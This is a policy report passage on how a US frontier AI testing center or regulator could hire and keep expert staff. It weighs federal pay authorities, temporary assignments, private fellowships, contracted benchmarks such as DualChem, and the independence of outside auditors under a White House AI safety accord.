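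This distinction may not reassure an applicant, who could lose the job either way. Deirdre Mulligan, who directed the Biden White House's AI initiative office, expected many people to "think twice" about federal work after the cuts. The Tech Force still drew tens of thousands of expressions of interest later, but it was recruiting mostly early-career technologists for temporary jobs, and they have much less to lose than a senior researcher at an AI company.

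Congress could give the center a permanent legal basis, which Transformer suggested might help it attract talent. That would make the center harder to abolish, but its new employees would still be on probation and its director could still lose the job within a week. Shorter probation, or a guaranteed payment after an early dismissal, would protect recruits more directly but would make it harder or more expensive to remove a bad hire.

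## Special pay and hiring authorities

Congress has given some agencies the power to pay specialists far more than the General Schedule allows. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can offer certain scientists up to $400,000, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets its own pay scale. The federal testing center has weaker powers, but could still use them to pay a senior engineer about $250,000. Agencies have rarely checked whether such powers help them hire or keep people. Under the most ambitious recent attempt, a new pay system for cybersecurity staff, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) hired four people in the first nine months.

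### Powers the testing center could use now

Most agencies can pay a recruitment bonus for a job that is hard to fill, or a retention bonus to someone who is likely to leave. Either can add up to 25% of salary a year, or 50% with OPM's approval, according to Mahmood. A new employee who takes a recruitment bonus must agree to stay for six months to four years. Agencies can also give awards of up to $10,000, or $25,000 with OPM's approval.

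A 25% bonus would give a grade 15 engineer on the top salary of $197,200 another $49,300, for total pay of $246,500. A 50% bonus would add little more, because total pay on the General Schedule can't exceed $253,100. Giving 60 engineers the 25% bonus would require no new law, but it would cost about $3 million a year, which is a lot for a center with a $10 million budget.

Senior scientific posts pay more, and the Institute for Progress expects the center to need them for senior researchers and team leads. Salary is capped at $228,000, but at an agency with a certified performance system, bonuses can raise total pay to the vice president's official salary, about $292,000 in 2026. A senior scientist at NIST with a 25% retention bonus could therefore earn $285,000. OPM decides how many of these posts each agency gets, so NIST can't create them freely.

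Another authority, critical position pay, lets OPM raise the salary for a job that demands extremely high expertise and matters to an important mission. An agency must show that it needs the higher salary to recruit or keep an exceptionally well-qualified person, and the law allows only 800 such positions across the government. Mahmood suggested using this authority for AI jobs to get past the limit on total pay, but the salary can't exceed $253,100 without the president's written approval. Agencies told GAO that they paid only seven people this way in fiscal year 2016.

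OPM can also raise pay for a whole occupation by setting "special rates." The Department of Veterans Affairs uses them for its IT staff, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2025). Special rates help most in the lower and middle grades because they can't exceed the ordinary $197,200 pay ceiling.

### Agencies with higher limits

Since 2003, the Pentagon has been able to hire "Highly Qualified Experts" from outside government for up to five years without the usual competition. It may employ up to 2,500 at a time and pay each one, including bonuses, as much as the vice president's official salary.

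The Pentagon has been slow to use its special hiring and pay authorities for AI. Its January 2026 AI strategy told the military services to use them, but about five months later none had announced doing so, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can’t Attract & Keep It*. The Pentagon's pay authorities also did not prevent a mass resignation in April 2025. Nearly every member of the Defense Digital Service, a small Pentagon technology team, quit that month, according to the Partnership for Public Service.

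Health agencies have used "Title 42" appointments, named for the part of federal law on public health, much more heavily. The Department of Health and Human Services can appoint scientists as special consultants or research fellows outside the civil service rules, and the law sets no dollar limit on their pay. GAO counted 6,697 of these employees in 2010, including 44% of the researchers and clinical staff at the National Institutes of Health. Anthony Fauci, who ran its infectious disease institute, earned about $480,000 in 2022, more than the president.

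For decades, the federal government has used Title 42 to pay thousands of scientists outside the normal scales. It is less clear how many of them would have refused ordinary federal pay. GAO found in 2012 that the Department of Health and Human Services lacked reliable data for overseeing its use of the authority.

The FDA's $400,000 limit comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and covers scientific and technical staff who work on regulating medical products. It is probably the best legal model for an AI regulator, because FDA scientists also judge test results from companies that could hire them for more money.

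| Power | Who can use it | Highest pay in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and retention bonuses | Most agencies | $253,100 in total on the General Schedule |
| Critical position pay | Up to 800 posts across government | $253,100, unless the president approves more |
| Senior scientific posts | Agencies with posts from OPM, including NIST | $228,000, or about $292,000 with bonuses |
| Highly Qualified Experts | Pentagon | About $292,000 in total |
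| Cybersecurity Talent Management System | DHS | About $292,000, or $379,650 in special cases |
| 21st Century Cures Act | FDA | $400,000 |
| Title 42 | Mainly health agencies | No dollar limit in the law |
| Financial regulators' own scales | SEC, bank regulators | No dollar limit in the law |

### Higher pay at the financial regulators

Congress let the main bank regulators set their own pay in 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, and gave the SEC a similar power in 2002. These agencies must try to keep their pay and benefits comparable with one another's, so a raise at one puts pressure on the others to follow. Experienced SEC lawyers can earn more than $250,000 a year. Several of the bank regulators also charge fees to the banks they supervise, so they don't have to ask Congress for salary money each year.

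The SEC is the best case for measuring the effect because it had a serious retention problem before the change. More than 1,000 employees, about a third of its staff, left between 1998 and 2000, according to GAO. In 2000, turnover among its lawyers, accountants and examiners was 15%, more than twice the rate in comparable federal jobs. The SEC's inspector general estimated that agency-wide attrition was 6.4% in fiscal year 2022, the highest in ten years.

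Higher pay probably helped, but it's unclear how much. Turnover among the same lawyers, accountants and examiners had already fallen to 9% in 2001, before the new pay scale took effect. The technology bubble had burst by then, and private firms had fewer jobs to offer. The 2022 figure also covers a broader group of staff. The evidence on recruitment is even weaker because there seems to be no good comparison of the SEC's applicants before and after the raise.

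An AI regulator would be hiring during a boom, so its turnover may be closer to the SEC's in 2000 than in the calmer years that followed. Despite good pay, the SEC's staff also fell from about 5,000 to 4,200 during the cuts of 2025, partly because the administration paid people to leave.

### The Cybersecurity Talent Management System

The Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) personnel system for cybersecurity staff is the closest precedent for a special pay scale for frontier AI experts. It covers a technical field in which skills change quickly and companies pay much more than the government. Congress authorized the system in 2014. In its 2021 rule, DHS argued that the standard job categories were too rigid to describe cybersecurity work and that inflexible pay made it hard to compete for talent.

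The DHS system pays people for their skills instead of assigning each job a grade. DHS advertises broadly, tests applicants, and matches those who pass to suitable work. Applicants can skip the USAJOBS process. Recruits get either a continuing appointment or a renewable fixed-term one, and salaries reflect the private market, with a supplement in expensive areas, Federal News Network reported.

The normal pay limit is the vice president's official salary, which was $255,800 when the rule came out. In special cases, the secretary of homeland security can approve up to 150% of level I of the Executive Schedule, according to FedScoop. This higher limit was $332,100 in 2021 and is now $379,650, almost exactly the top salary OpenAI advertised for an evaluation engineer, but OpenAI also offered stock.

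The Department of Homeland Security's cyber talent program launched in November 2021, seven years after the law authorizing it. Max Stier of the Partnership for Public Service had told a House hearing that July that the wait was "too long," according to FCW's *DHS recent hiring sprint shows promise, but lawmakers still see gaps* (2021). The program aimed to make 150 hires by the end of September 2022 but had made four with a month left, according to Defense One's *Almost No One Has Been Hired Through DHS' Much-Hyped Cyber Talent Program* (2022).

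| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | 4 hires |
| April 2023 | 80 hires |
| June 2024 | 345 job offers, 189 current employees |

The April 2023 count comes from Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023). The last count comes from congressional testimony by Eric Hysen, the department's chief information officer, reported in Government Executive's *DHS cyber hiring program got off on the wrong foot, CIO says* (2024). Hysen admitted that the department had taken too long to start and that hiring was slower than expected.

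From April 2023 to June 2024, the DHS system added about eight people a month. At that rate, DHS would have needed some 20 years to fill its almost 2,000 cybersecurity vacancies, while a regulator could hire about 60 frontier AI experts in eight months. The eight-month estimate is optimistic, because about half of the DHS recruits were entry-level and experienced AI researchers would be harder to find. But building the system was the slow part, and a new regulator could save years by copying existing rules.

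Hysen also said that the system had a two-year retention rate of 94%, better than the technology industry's. But only four people had joined by August 2022, so hardly anyone could have completed two years when he testified, and 94% can't be a true two-year rate. It may be the share of all recruits who were still there, many of whom had joined only a few months earlier.

The system's probation rules became a serious weakness in early 2025. Everyone hired through it serves three years of probation, and close to 99% of its staff at CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, were still on probation when the mass firings began, a former personnel officer said in CBS News' *Cybersecurity agency's top recruits decimated by DOGE cuts*. Some of the dismissed CISA staff had given up seven-figure private-sector salaries. CISA later tried to contact dismissed employees to reinstate them under a court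 order, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA works to contact probationary employees for reinstatement after court order* (2025).

A special authority for AI experts could easily repeat this mistake, because lawmakers may see long probation as a fair exchange for high pay.

No one has properly measured the effect of the higher pay. GAO looked at five departments with large cybersecurity workforces and found that none had evaluated whether its efforts to recruit and retain those workers were effective. DHS said it planned to, but gave no date. The Commerce Department said it monitored its results but provided no evidence. GAO made 23 recommendations to the five departments. By March 2026 they had carried out one, at Veterans Affairs, according to GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026). Commerce doesn't expect to finish carrying out one of the recommendations it received until February 2029, GAO reported.

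### CISA's retention bonuses

CISA also paid retention bonuses under a program that its predecessor started in 2015. Employees in eligible jobs got an extra 10% of salary, and those with unusual skills got 20% to 25%, according to MeriTalk. The program cost more than $138 million from 2020 to 2024.

The DHS inspector general found that CISA had managed its retention bonuses badly. The personnel office kept no records of who received the bonuses or how much they got (The Record, *DHS inspector general*). At least 240 ineligible employees in a support office received $21,000 to $25,000 a year (FedManager, *Money Meant to Retain Top Cyber Talent Was Misused by CISA*). The agency also made $1.4 million in back payments that the rules did not permit (Bloomberg Government, *Cyber Agency Wasted Federal Funds for Staffing, Watchdog Finds*, 2025).

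The published figures don't establish MeriTalk's claim that most of the money went to the wrong people. If all 240 ineligible employees had received about $23,000 a year for five years, their payments would have come to around $28 million, a fifth of the total. The auditors' broader complaint was that CISA had defined the program too broadly. By late 2025 it covered nearly half of the agency's employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency* (2025). Geller reported in *CISA audit sparks debate about cybersecurity pay incentives* that some CISA staff said the audit lacked context and could give the administration an excuse to end a vital program.

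The administration decided to end CISA's bonuses by September 30, 2026, and to rely on the talent management system instead. More than 70% of CISA's Cybersecurity Division had been getting the bonuses. The new system would let CISA pay some people about as much as before, but as salary. Moving employees into it is difficult because they have to apply and compete for a place, people familiar with the plan told Cybersecurity Dive. One of these people called the new system "a much better program" but doubted that CISA could make the change in time.

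CISA was preparing to bring in about 250 new employees in September 2026 (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). It is unclear how many of them will be on the special pay scale, so it's too early to tell whether the switch has worked.

### Proposals for new powers

Mahmood's proposal for up to 20 "Highly Qualified AI Experts" per agency would extend the Pentagon's power to the rest of the government. If Congress copied the Pentagon's limit of about $292,000, these experts would earn less than Anthropic's minimum salary for red-teamers, $320,000. A limit of 20 would also be tight for an AI regulator inside the Commerce Department, which would have to share the places with the rest of the department.

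The Institute for Law & AI's proposed authority for hiring AI security experts in a crisis is meant mainly to save time, because even expedited appointments routinely take three to six months. A permanent regulator could wait somewhat longer for staff, but it would benefit from the same simpler rules.

Mahmood also proposes that Congress give the Tech Force $50 million, enough for OPM to pay a third of each fellow's salary if there are 1,000 fellows earning the program's minimum of $150,000. Fellows would earn no more than they do now, but agencies would pay less for each one. That could encourage agencies to hire more, since by mid-2026 OPM had more vetted candidates than agencies were hiring.

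The AI Talent Act, a bill from late 2025, focuses on recruitment. It would support specialized teams for hiring AI and other technical staff, and let agencies share candidates whom experts in the field had already assessed. This would help an agency that can't judge a frontier AI expert's work, but the bill would not change the pay ceilings.

A House bill from November 2026 would give federal technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs. Its sponsor, Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, wants to "open the door" to longer service (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). He had earlier welcomed the Tech Force's aim but complained that the administration had just spent a year "firing or forcing out" thousands of technologists (Walkinshaw, *Walkinshaw Statement on Trump Administration’s Band-Aid Solution to Rebuild Federal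 Tech Talent*).

The first Tech Force recruits started in May 2026, so their two-year terms will begin to expire in spring 2028. A regulator that had trained some of them to test models would want to keep the best. OPM's director has also suggested creating Tech Force tracks for particular departments (Robles 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). A Commerce track could recruit for model testing from the start.

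The Partnership for Public Service's plan for market-based pay would replace the general pay system instead of adding more exceptions to it. That would be fairer to the many technologists who don't work on AI, but it would require much broader legislation, and average market pay for computer scientists would still be far below what frontier AI experts earn.

The proposed FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act would each create a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Such a regulator would start with Commerce's existing pay powers unless the law creating it added others. Pay would matter especially under the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would work alongside people earning several times as much, and the companies could offer them jobs.

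### What million-dollar salaries would cost

None of the proposals for special AI pay comes close to matching the companies' offers to senior researchers. If Congress went much further and raised the salaries of 100 experts from $195,200, the figure in the Institute for Progress's estimate, to $1 million, salary spending would rise by about $80.5 million a year.

That is about 0.001% of federal spending, but it nearly equals the $84 million that the institute proposed for a fully equipped testing center and is eight times the center's 2026 appropriation. The same money would cover about 176 more employees at ordinary federal pay, along with their overhead and computing. Million-dollar salaries therefore make sense only if the center can't find enough good people for less.

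Raising pay for fewer people, or by less, costs far less.

| People | New salary | Added cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 million | $80.5 million |
| 60 | $1 million | $48.3 million |
| 60 | $500,000 | $18.3 million |
| 60 | $400,000 (FDA limit) | $12.3 million |
| 20 | $500,000 | $6.1 million |

These sums exclude pension contributions, which could add a good deal if the whole salary counted toward a pension. Congress could avoid most of that increase by treating the extra pay as an allowance, as the British institute does.

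A salary of $1 million would be more than the $720,000 a year in salary and stock assumed earlier for a mid-career engineer at an AI company, but less than the $1.3 million assumed for a senior researcher. It would also do little to compensate someone who would forfeit $9 million in unvested stock by leaving. The 20 salaries of $500,000 look like better value. They would go to the people who design the tests and train everyone else, and the regulator could hire less experienced engineers on normal pay to work under them.

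### Objections to special pay

Special pay creates resentment inside an agency. A DHS cybersecurity expert at the top of the special range earns more than any cabinet secretary and nearly twice as much as a grade 15 colleague who may do similar work. Putting the whole staff on a new scale, as the SEC did, reduces the problem but costs more. This would be easier for a new regulator than for CISA because a new regulator could set its pay scale before hiring anyone. Some pay inequality would remain between its AI researchers and its lawyers, as it does at AI companies.

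Favoritism is a more serious risk. A manager who can skip open competition and choose each person's salary can reward friends or political allies. The DHS system partly reduces this risk, because applicants have to pass a test and their skills help determine their pay. A regulator could add outside experts to its hiring panels and publish the salaries it pays. It would also need better records than CISA kept, so that auditors could check its payments.

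Voters may also object to public servants earning several times what they do. In 2020 President Trump removed the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, mainly over its outsourcing of technology jobs. He also complained that its chief executive earned about $8 million, even though the money came from electricity customers rather than taxpayers. Charging AI companies for the cost of regulation might still make high pay easier to defend, as similar fees do at the bank regulators. Salaries of $400,000 would also attract less attention than salaries of $1 million, because the FDA and other health agencies can already pay the lower amount.

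Special pay and hiring authorities could help despite the pay gap with AI companies. A regulator may need only about 60 frontier AI experts, and most of them wouldn't need their industry pay fully matched. A pay limit of $400,000 could be enough for people already willing to go without company stock. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that employing hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would be too expensive, which is a fair point, at least at the budgets Congress has so far been willing to provide.

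Federal employees whose basic salary reaches 86.5% of level II of the Executive Schedule may not, for a year after leaving, contact their old agency to influence it on someone else's behalf. In 2026 that threshold is $197,220, which is $20 above the General Schedule ceiling, so almost anyone on special pay would cross it. The rule would rarely stop an engineer from returning to technical work at an AI company, but it could discourage those who hoped to advise companies on dealing with the regulator.

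Finally, skeptics can point out that agencies barely use some of the powers they have, so new ones may also go unused. Only seven people received critical position pay when the law allowed 800, which is strong evidence for this. Part of the reason is that the power to pay more does not come with a larger budget. Officials at all five departments in GAO's 2025 review complained of inadequate funding. The pay limits are also low enough that a manager may not think another $50,000 is worth months of paperwork when the candidate has an offer of $500,000.

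The testing center could find out cheaply whether higher pay helps. Existing law appears to let it offer senior scientists $285,000, and paying ten of them that much instead of $195,200 would cost about $900,000 more a year. If strong candidates still turned the center down, Congress would have a much better case for adopting the FDA's limit or a higher one.

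## Fellowships, temporary assignments and outside auditors

Even with higher pay, a regulator might not manage to hire every frontier AI expert it needs. It could also borrow experts or have outsiders do some of the testing. Universities and nonprofits can already lend staff to an agency for up to four years, but AI companies mostly can't. Finding independent experts is the harder problem, because many outside experts have ties to AI companies or to donors who want to influence AI policy.

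### Temporary assignments and part-time officials

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies take staff on loan from universities, nonprofits, federally funded research centers, and state and local governments. The person must have worked for the lending organization for at least 90 days. An assignment can last up to two years, and the parties can extend it once for up to two more. After four continuous years, the person must return to the lending organization for at least 12 months, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

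The agency and the organization lending the employee negotiate whether the agency covers all, part or none of the salary. A foundation can give the organization money for the rest, which offers a legal way around the federal pay ceiling. If a nonprofit paid a researcher $300,000 a year, for example, the agency could contribute $195,200 and a foundation the other $104,800. Ten such researchers would cost the foundation about $1 million a year.

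For-profit companies, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, can't lend staff under the act. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study frontier models, probably can. If so, an engineer who left Google for one of them would become eligible after 90 days.

The paperwork usually takes three to six months and can take a year, so these assignments are not much faster than ordinary hiring. The lending organization can also end an assignment at any time. One expert told the Institute for Law & AI that academics sometimes struggle to get their universities to release them even with plenty of notice. The Institute for Progress considers temporary assignments a stopgap that could not staff even its "limited" version of the testing center.

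The Pentagon borrows employees from companies through a separate program, the Public-Private Talent Exchange, which Congress authorized in the defense law for fiscal year 2017. An employee can work there for three months to two years, or up to four years with renewals. The company keeps paying the employee and may not bill the government for that pay. Mahmood wants Congress to extend the exchange to AI jobs at other agencies.

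The exchange would suit a regulator less well than it suits the Pentagon, because the law bars participants from seeing other firms' trade secrets that would be commercially valuable to their own employer. An OpenAI engineer on loan to the testing center could hardly work on an unreleased Anthropic model without seeing such information.

Agencies can also appoint an "expert or consultant" from anywhere, including an AI company. Pay can't exceed the base rate for the top of grade 15, $164,301 in 2026, but appointees may waive it and keep their outside salaries. Appointees may not do the work of an agency's regular employees or fill in during staff shortages. That rules out much of what a regulator would want from them, such as testing models, because its regular employees would already be doing that work.

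Many part-time appointees are special government employees, a category that Congress created in 1962. They can keep an outside job, but an agency can appoint them only if it expects them to work no more than 130 days in a year. That is half a working year, so filling 60 full-time posts this way would take at least 120 people.

Special government employees face looser ethics rules than full-time officials, but they still need a waiver to handle matters that affect their own finances. The White House gave waivers to David Sacks, who worked on AI policy as a special government employee while remaining at his venture capital firm. Democratic senators criticized the arrangement. A waiver for someone who tests a company's models would probably be even more controversial.

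| Route | Who is eligible | Usual length | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits, research centers, and state and local governments | Up to 2 years, plus 2 more | Agency, lender or both |
| Pentagon exchange | Company employees | 3 months to 2 years, at most 4 | The company |
| Expert or consultant | Anyone | 1 year, plus 1 more; no limit for occasional work | Agency, or nobody if the expert waives pay |
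| Special government employee | Anyone with another valid appointment | Up to 130 days a year | Agency, or nobody |
| Private fellowship | People the program selects | Often 1 to 2 years | Donors, sometimes with the host office |

### Privately funded fellowships

Private fellowship programs recruit specialists, teach them how government works, and often pay them while they work in a government office. TechCongress, a nonprofit that placed its first fellows in 2016, puts technologists in congressional offices for about a year. It placed more than 100 in its first decade. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022, specializes in AI and biotechnology and places fellows in federal agencies and think tanks as well as congressional offices.

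Congressional ethics rules allow outside organizations to pay fellows. Federal agencies need a specific legal basis for this arrangement because the law generally forbids outsiders to pay officials for government work. Agencies often use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

Some fellows stay in government. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher, joined Senator Ron Wyden's office through TechCongress and later became a permanent adviser there. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has run a much larger science fellowship since 1973, estimates that 40% to 50% of its fellows continue in policy work for at least a year afterward. Another 20% to 25% return to their previous sector. There seems to be no independent count of how many Horizon fellows have stayed in government.

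*Government as an Employer of AI Talent* (Hague, Oxenstierna and Oschinski, 2025) reports that some participants at a 2024 meeting of people who work on federal AI hiring said nearly everyone in certain fellowship programs had extended their stay. These participants credited the programs with giving newcomers a group of peers to share problems with. The claim is anecdotal, and the programs included the U.S. Digital Service, whose staff mostly build software.

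Fellowships have so far supplied far more policy advisers than people who can test frontier models. Congress has few of either. According to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026), no House member appears to have anyone on their personal staff who works only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, is recruiting a fellow directly for the Congress that begins in January 2027.

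Critics object to who pays for the fellowships. In 2023 Politico reported that Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has long treated AI as a possible catastrophic risk. Its backer, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Critics feared that Horizon's fellows would steer Congress toward rules that favored the leading companies. Horizon replied that it does not direct its fellows' work and leaves that to the offices that host them.

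Politico also found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund a group of AAAS fellows working on AI in Congress. AAAS said the companies had no role in choosing or placing the fellows.

These replies are partly reasonable, since an office can ignore a fellow's advice or end the assignment. But donors can influence a program without instructing any fellow, because they decide which programs exist and therefore what kind of people apply. The risk is greater at a regulator, where a fellow might help decide whether a company's model is safe. A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing fellows itself, publishing who pays them, and refusing money from companies it oversees.

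### Reserves and a NIST foundation

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a National AI Reserve Corps, a group of pre-cleared experts for emergencies. Its members would serve as special government employees, train together regularly, and have pay and job protection similar to military reservists'. The corps could be based at the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or NIST.

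The Army tried something similar in June 2025, when it commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels. The four, who included Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer, were to advise the Army on technology while keeping their jobs.

Instead of creating a reserve, the government could sign "zero-hour" contracts with experts, paying them a retainer and calling on them only when needed. It could also sign umbrella contracts with several firms that already employ people with clearances, then order work from them at short notice. The Institute for Law & AI warns that such contracts take a long time to set up, so agencies would have to start well before a crisis.

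Mahmood's Tech Force Reserve would begin at the Pentagon, with $100 million from Congress for pay and clearances. Someone who worked all 130 days at the top General Schedule rate would earn about $98,600, and a Top Secret clearance costs around $5,000, so the money would cover more than 900 reservists for a year. Secretary Hegseth could start a smaller pilot under existing law.

The reservists who know most about current models would often be AI company employees. After an accident at OpenAI, a regulator could not properly have employees of OpenAI or its competitors investigate, so the reserve would need enough academics and nonprofit researchers to investigate without them.

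The EPIC Act would create a nonprofit NIST Foundation that could raise money from companies and philanthropies. The Institute for Progress suggests using it to fund large fellowship programs and research partnerships, with Congress still paying for the testing center's core work. Members introduced the bill in the previous Congress and again in this one. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, they will have to introduce it again.

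The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has had such a foundation for decades, and one of its projects shows the risk of accepting industry money. NIH planned a $100 million trial of moderate drinking, funded mostly by alcohol companies through the foundation. In 2018 it canceled the trial after finding that its officials had sought the companies' money and that the design seemed likely to favor a finding of health benefits. A NIST Foundation could accept AI companies' money for general training but refuse it for anything that affects how the center tests their models.

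### Contracted testing and the Scale AI partnership

An agency can also have an outside organization build or run its tests. The ethics laws for federal employees don't apply to contractors in the same way, so contractors' staff usually don't have to sell their stock, although contracting rules restrict some conflicts of interest. The Institute for Progress's budget for an "equipped" testing center leaves about $7 million a year for contracts and grants, enough for specialized help but not for most of the center's work.

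One example is the center's partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI models. The two signed a joint research agreement in February 2025 and released their first benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Federal law lets a government laboratory contribute staff and equipment to this type of agreement but not money, so Scale had to cover its own costs.

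DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be useful or harmful, such as how to synthesize a particular substance. Experts assembled the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half correctly. The best reached roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognized that the information could be dangerous.

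The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale's global head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the company could build similar tests in any other field. The partnership gave a center with perhaps 30 staff a test it might have struggled to build alone. But the work took 20 months, and AI companies released several generations of models in that time.

Scale also has a conflict of interest, because Meta, whose models the center may have to test, bought 49% of the company in June 2025. There is no sign that this affected DualChem, but Fenkell stressed that a benchmark is trustworthy only if models have never seen the questions. A company that learned the questions could train its models to do well on them. A regulator using a contractor's test would want its own staff to write some secret questions and compare the results.

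### The outside auditors under the White House accord

Under the accord of September 29, 2026, the AI companies arrange their own outside checks. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX pledged to monitor their models, have an internal team check their safeguards, and bring in an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work. An independent committee of each company's board would oversee the process. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that President Trump called the accord morally binding, though it creates no legal requirements.

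On December 3 the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They have until January 31, 2027, to put minimum internal standards in place. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

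Each company chooses its own auditor and, since it does the hiring, presumably pays any fee. Anthropic had named three evaluators by mid-October: METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also sets out conditions for independence, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. METR relies on donations and has traditionally not charged companies for its evaluations. Accenture, by contrast, also has a business helping customers adopt Anthropic's models.

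On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that their access fell short of Sam Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

These audits have no common standard. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and a firm might audit safeguards it had helped design. Desai's company sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the gaps are real. Another auditor similarly argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that careful auditors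 need protection from competitors who cut corners.

Illinois law requires audits of AI developers. An opinion column, CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), objected that the profession the law relies on does not yet exist. Accountants have started to build one. Their American professional body now offers an audit of a company's security controls together with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

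Some critics think close access will weaken the auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, warned that auditors given a desk and a badge at a company make friends with the staff and then find it hard to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Both also objected to Anthropic's right to remove sensitive information from published findings. Dario Amodei says the company may not remove a finding just because it is unfavorable.

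Keeping auditors at a distance also has a drawback. Chiodo himself argued that a million documents are useless to auditors who can't talk to the people who wrote them. Rotating auditors between companies might help, since they would have less time to make friends at any one of them.

Other critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose supporters worry about catastrophic risks from AI (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). An evaluator with strong views could exaggerate a danger, just as one who needs the company's business could play it down. Publishing the evaluation methods lets others check for both biases, at least where secrecy isn't essential.

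Outside auditors don't solve the shortage of experts either. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the team that built the model. Auditors would have to recruit those people from the same small pool as the government. METR already works with Anthropic and OpenAI. If it also lent researchers to a regulator, the regulator would have to keep them from reviewing METR's own work.

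### What changes when someone else pays the auditor

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India. Factories there used to choose and pay the firms that measured their emissions, and those firms often reported readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state regulator, that tested a different system at about half of 473 factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate work.

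Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the source of payment. Repeating a pollution reading is also easier than checking a judgment about a frontier model. But the result suggests that a regulator should assign AI auditors itself and charge the companies for them. The regulator would also need staff who could repeat some of the tests.

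American public companies still pay their own financial auditors, even after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from it. In 2002 Congress put independent board committees in charge of hiring auditors, barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and created a board to inspect audit firms. The White House accord also has board committees, but it has no ban on consulting and no inspector.

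### Experts who return to industry

Critics of lending experts to government expect them to go easy on companies that may employ them later. Ambitious officials may instead be tougher, because strict enforcement shows off their skills. Researchers have found evidence of both.

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) tracked 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 accounting cases between 1990 and 2007. On the whole, those who left for law firms that defended clients against the SEC had enforced the law more aggressively. The main exception was lawyers who joined firms based in Washington, where contacts may matter more. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more regulators moved to private jobs when enforcement was strict, which suggests that banks hired them for their knowledge of the rules.

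In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and to other firms where they might have hoped to work. They also found that the resulting patents were of lower quality.

The difference may come from how visible the work is. An SEC lawyer argues against skilled opponents in public, where a weak case is embarrassing. A patent examiner makes many low-profile decisions, mostly alone. A model tester whose reports stay secret is probably more like the examiner, so a regulator has reason to publish what it can and have a second person review each result.

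The problem is worse for experts on loan, because an engineer on leave from Google knows which company will decide on their next promotion, while the officials in these studies could only guess who might hire them later. Barring the engineer from testing Google's models would help, but they could still be too harsh on competitors. Academics on loan from universities pose less risk, although some also consult for AI companies or depend on them for research funding.

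### The experts an agency can't borrow

Under federal policy, only officials may make "inherently governmental" decisions, which would include fining a company or awarding a contract. People on temporary assignments can lead projects, but neither they nor outside experts and consultants may supervise federal employees. A regulator therefore needs permanent managers, who will manage badly if they don't understand the work.

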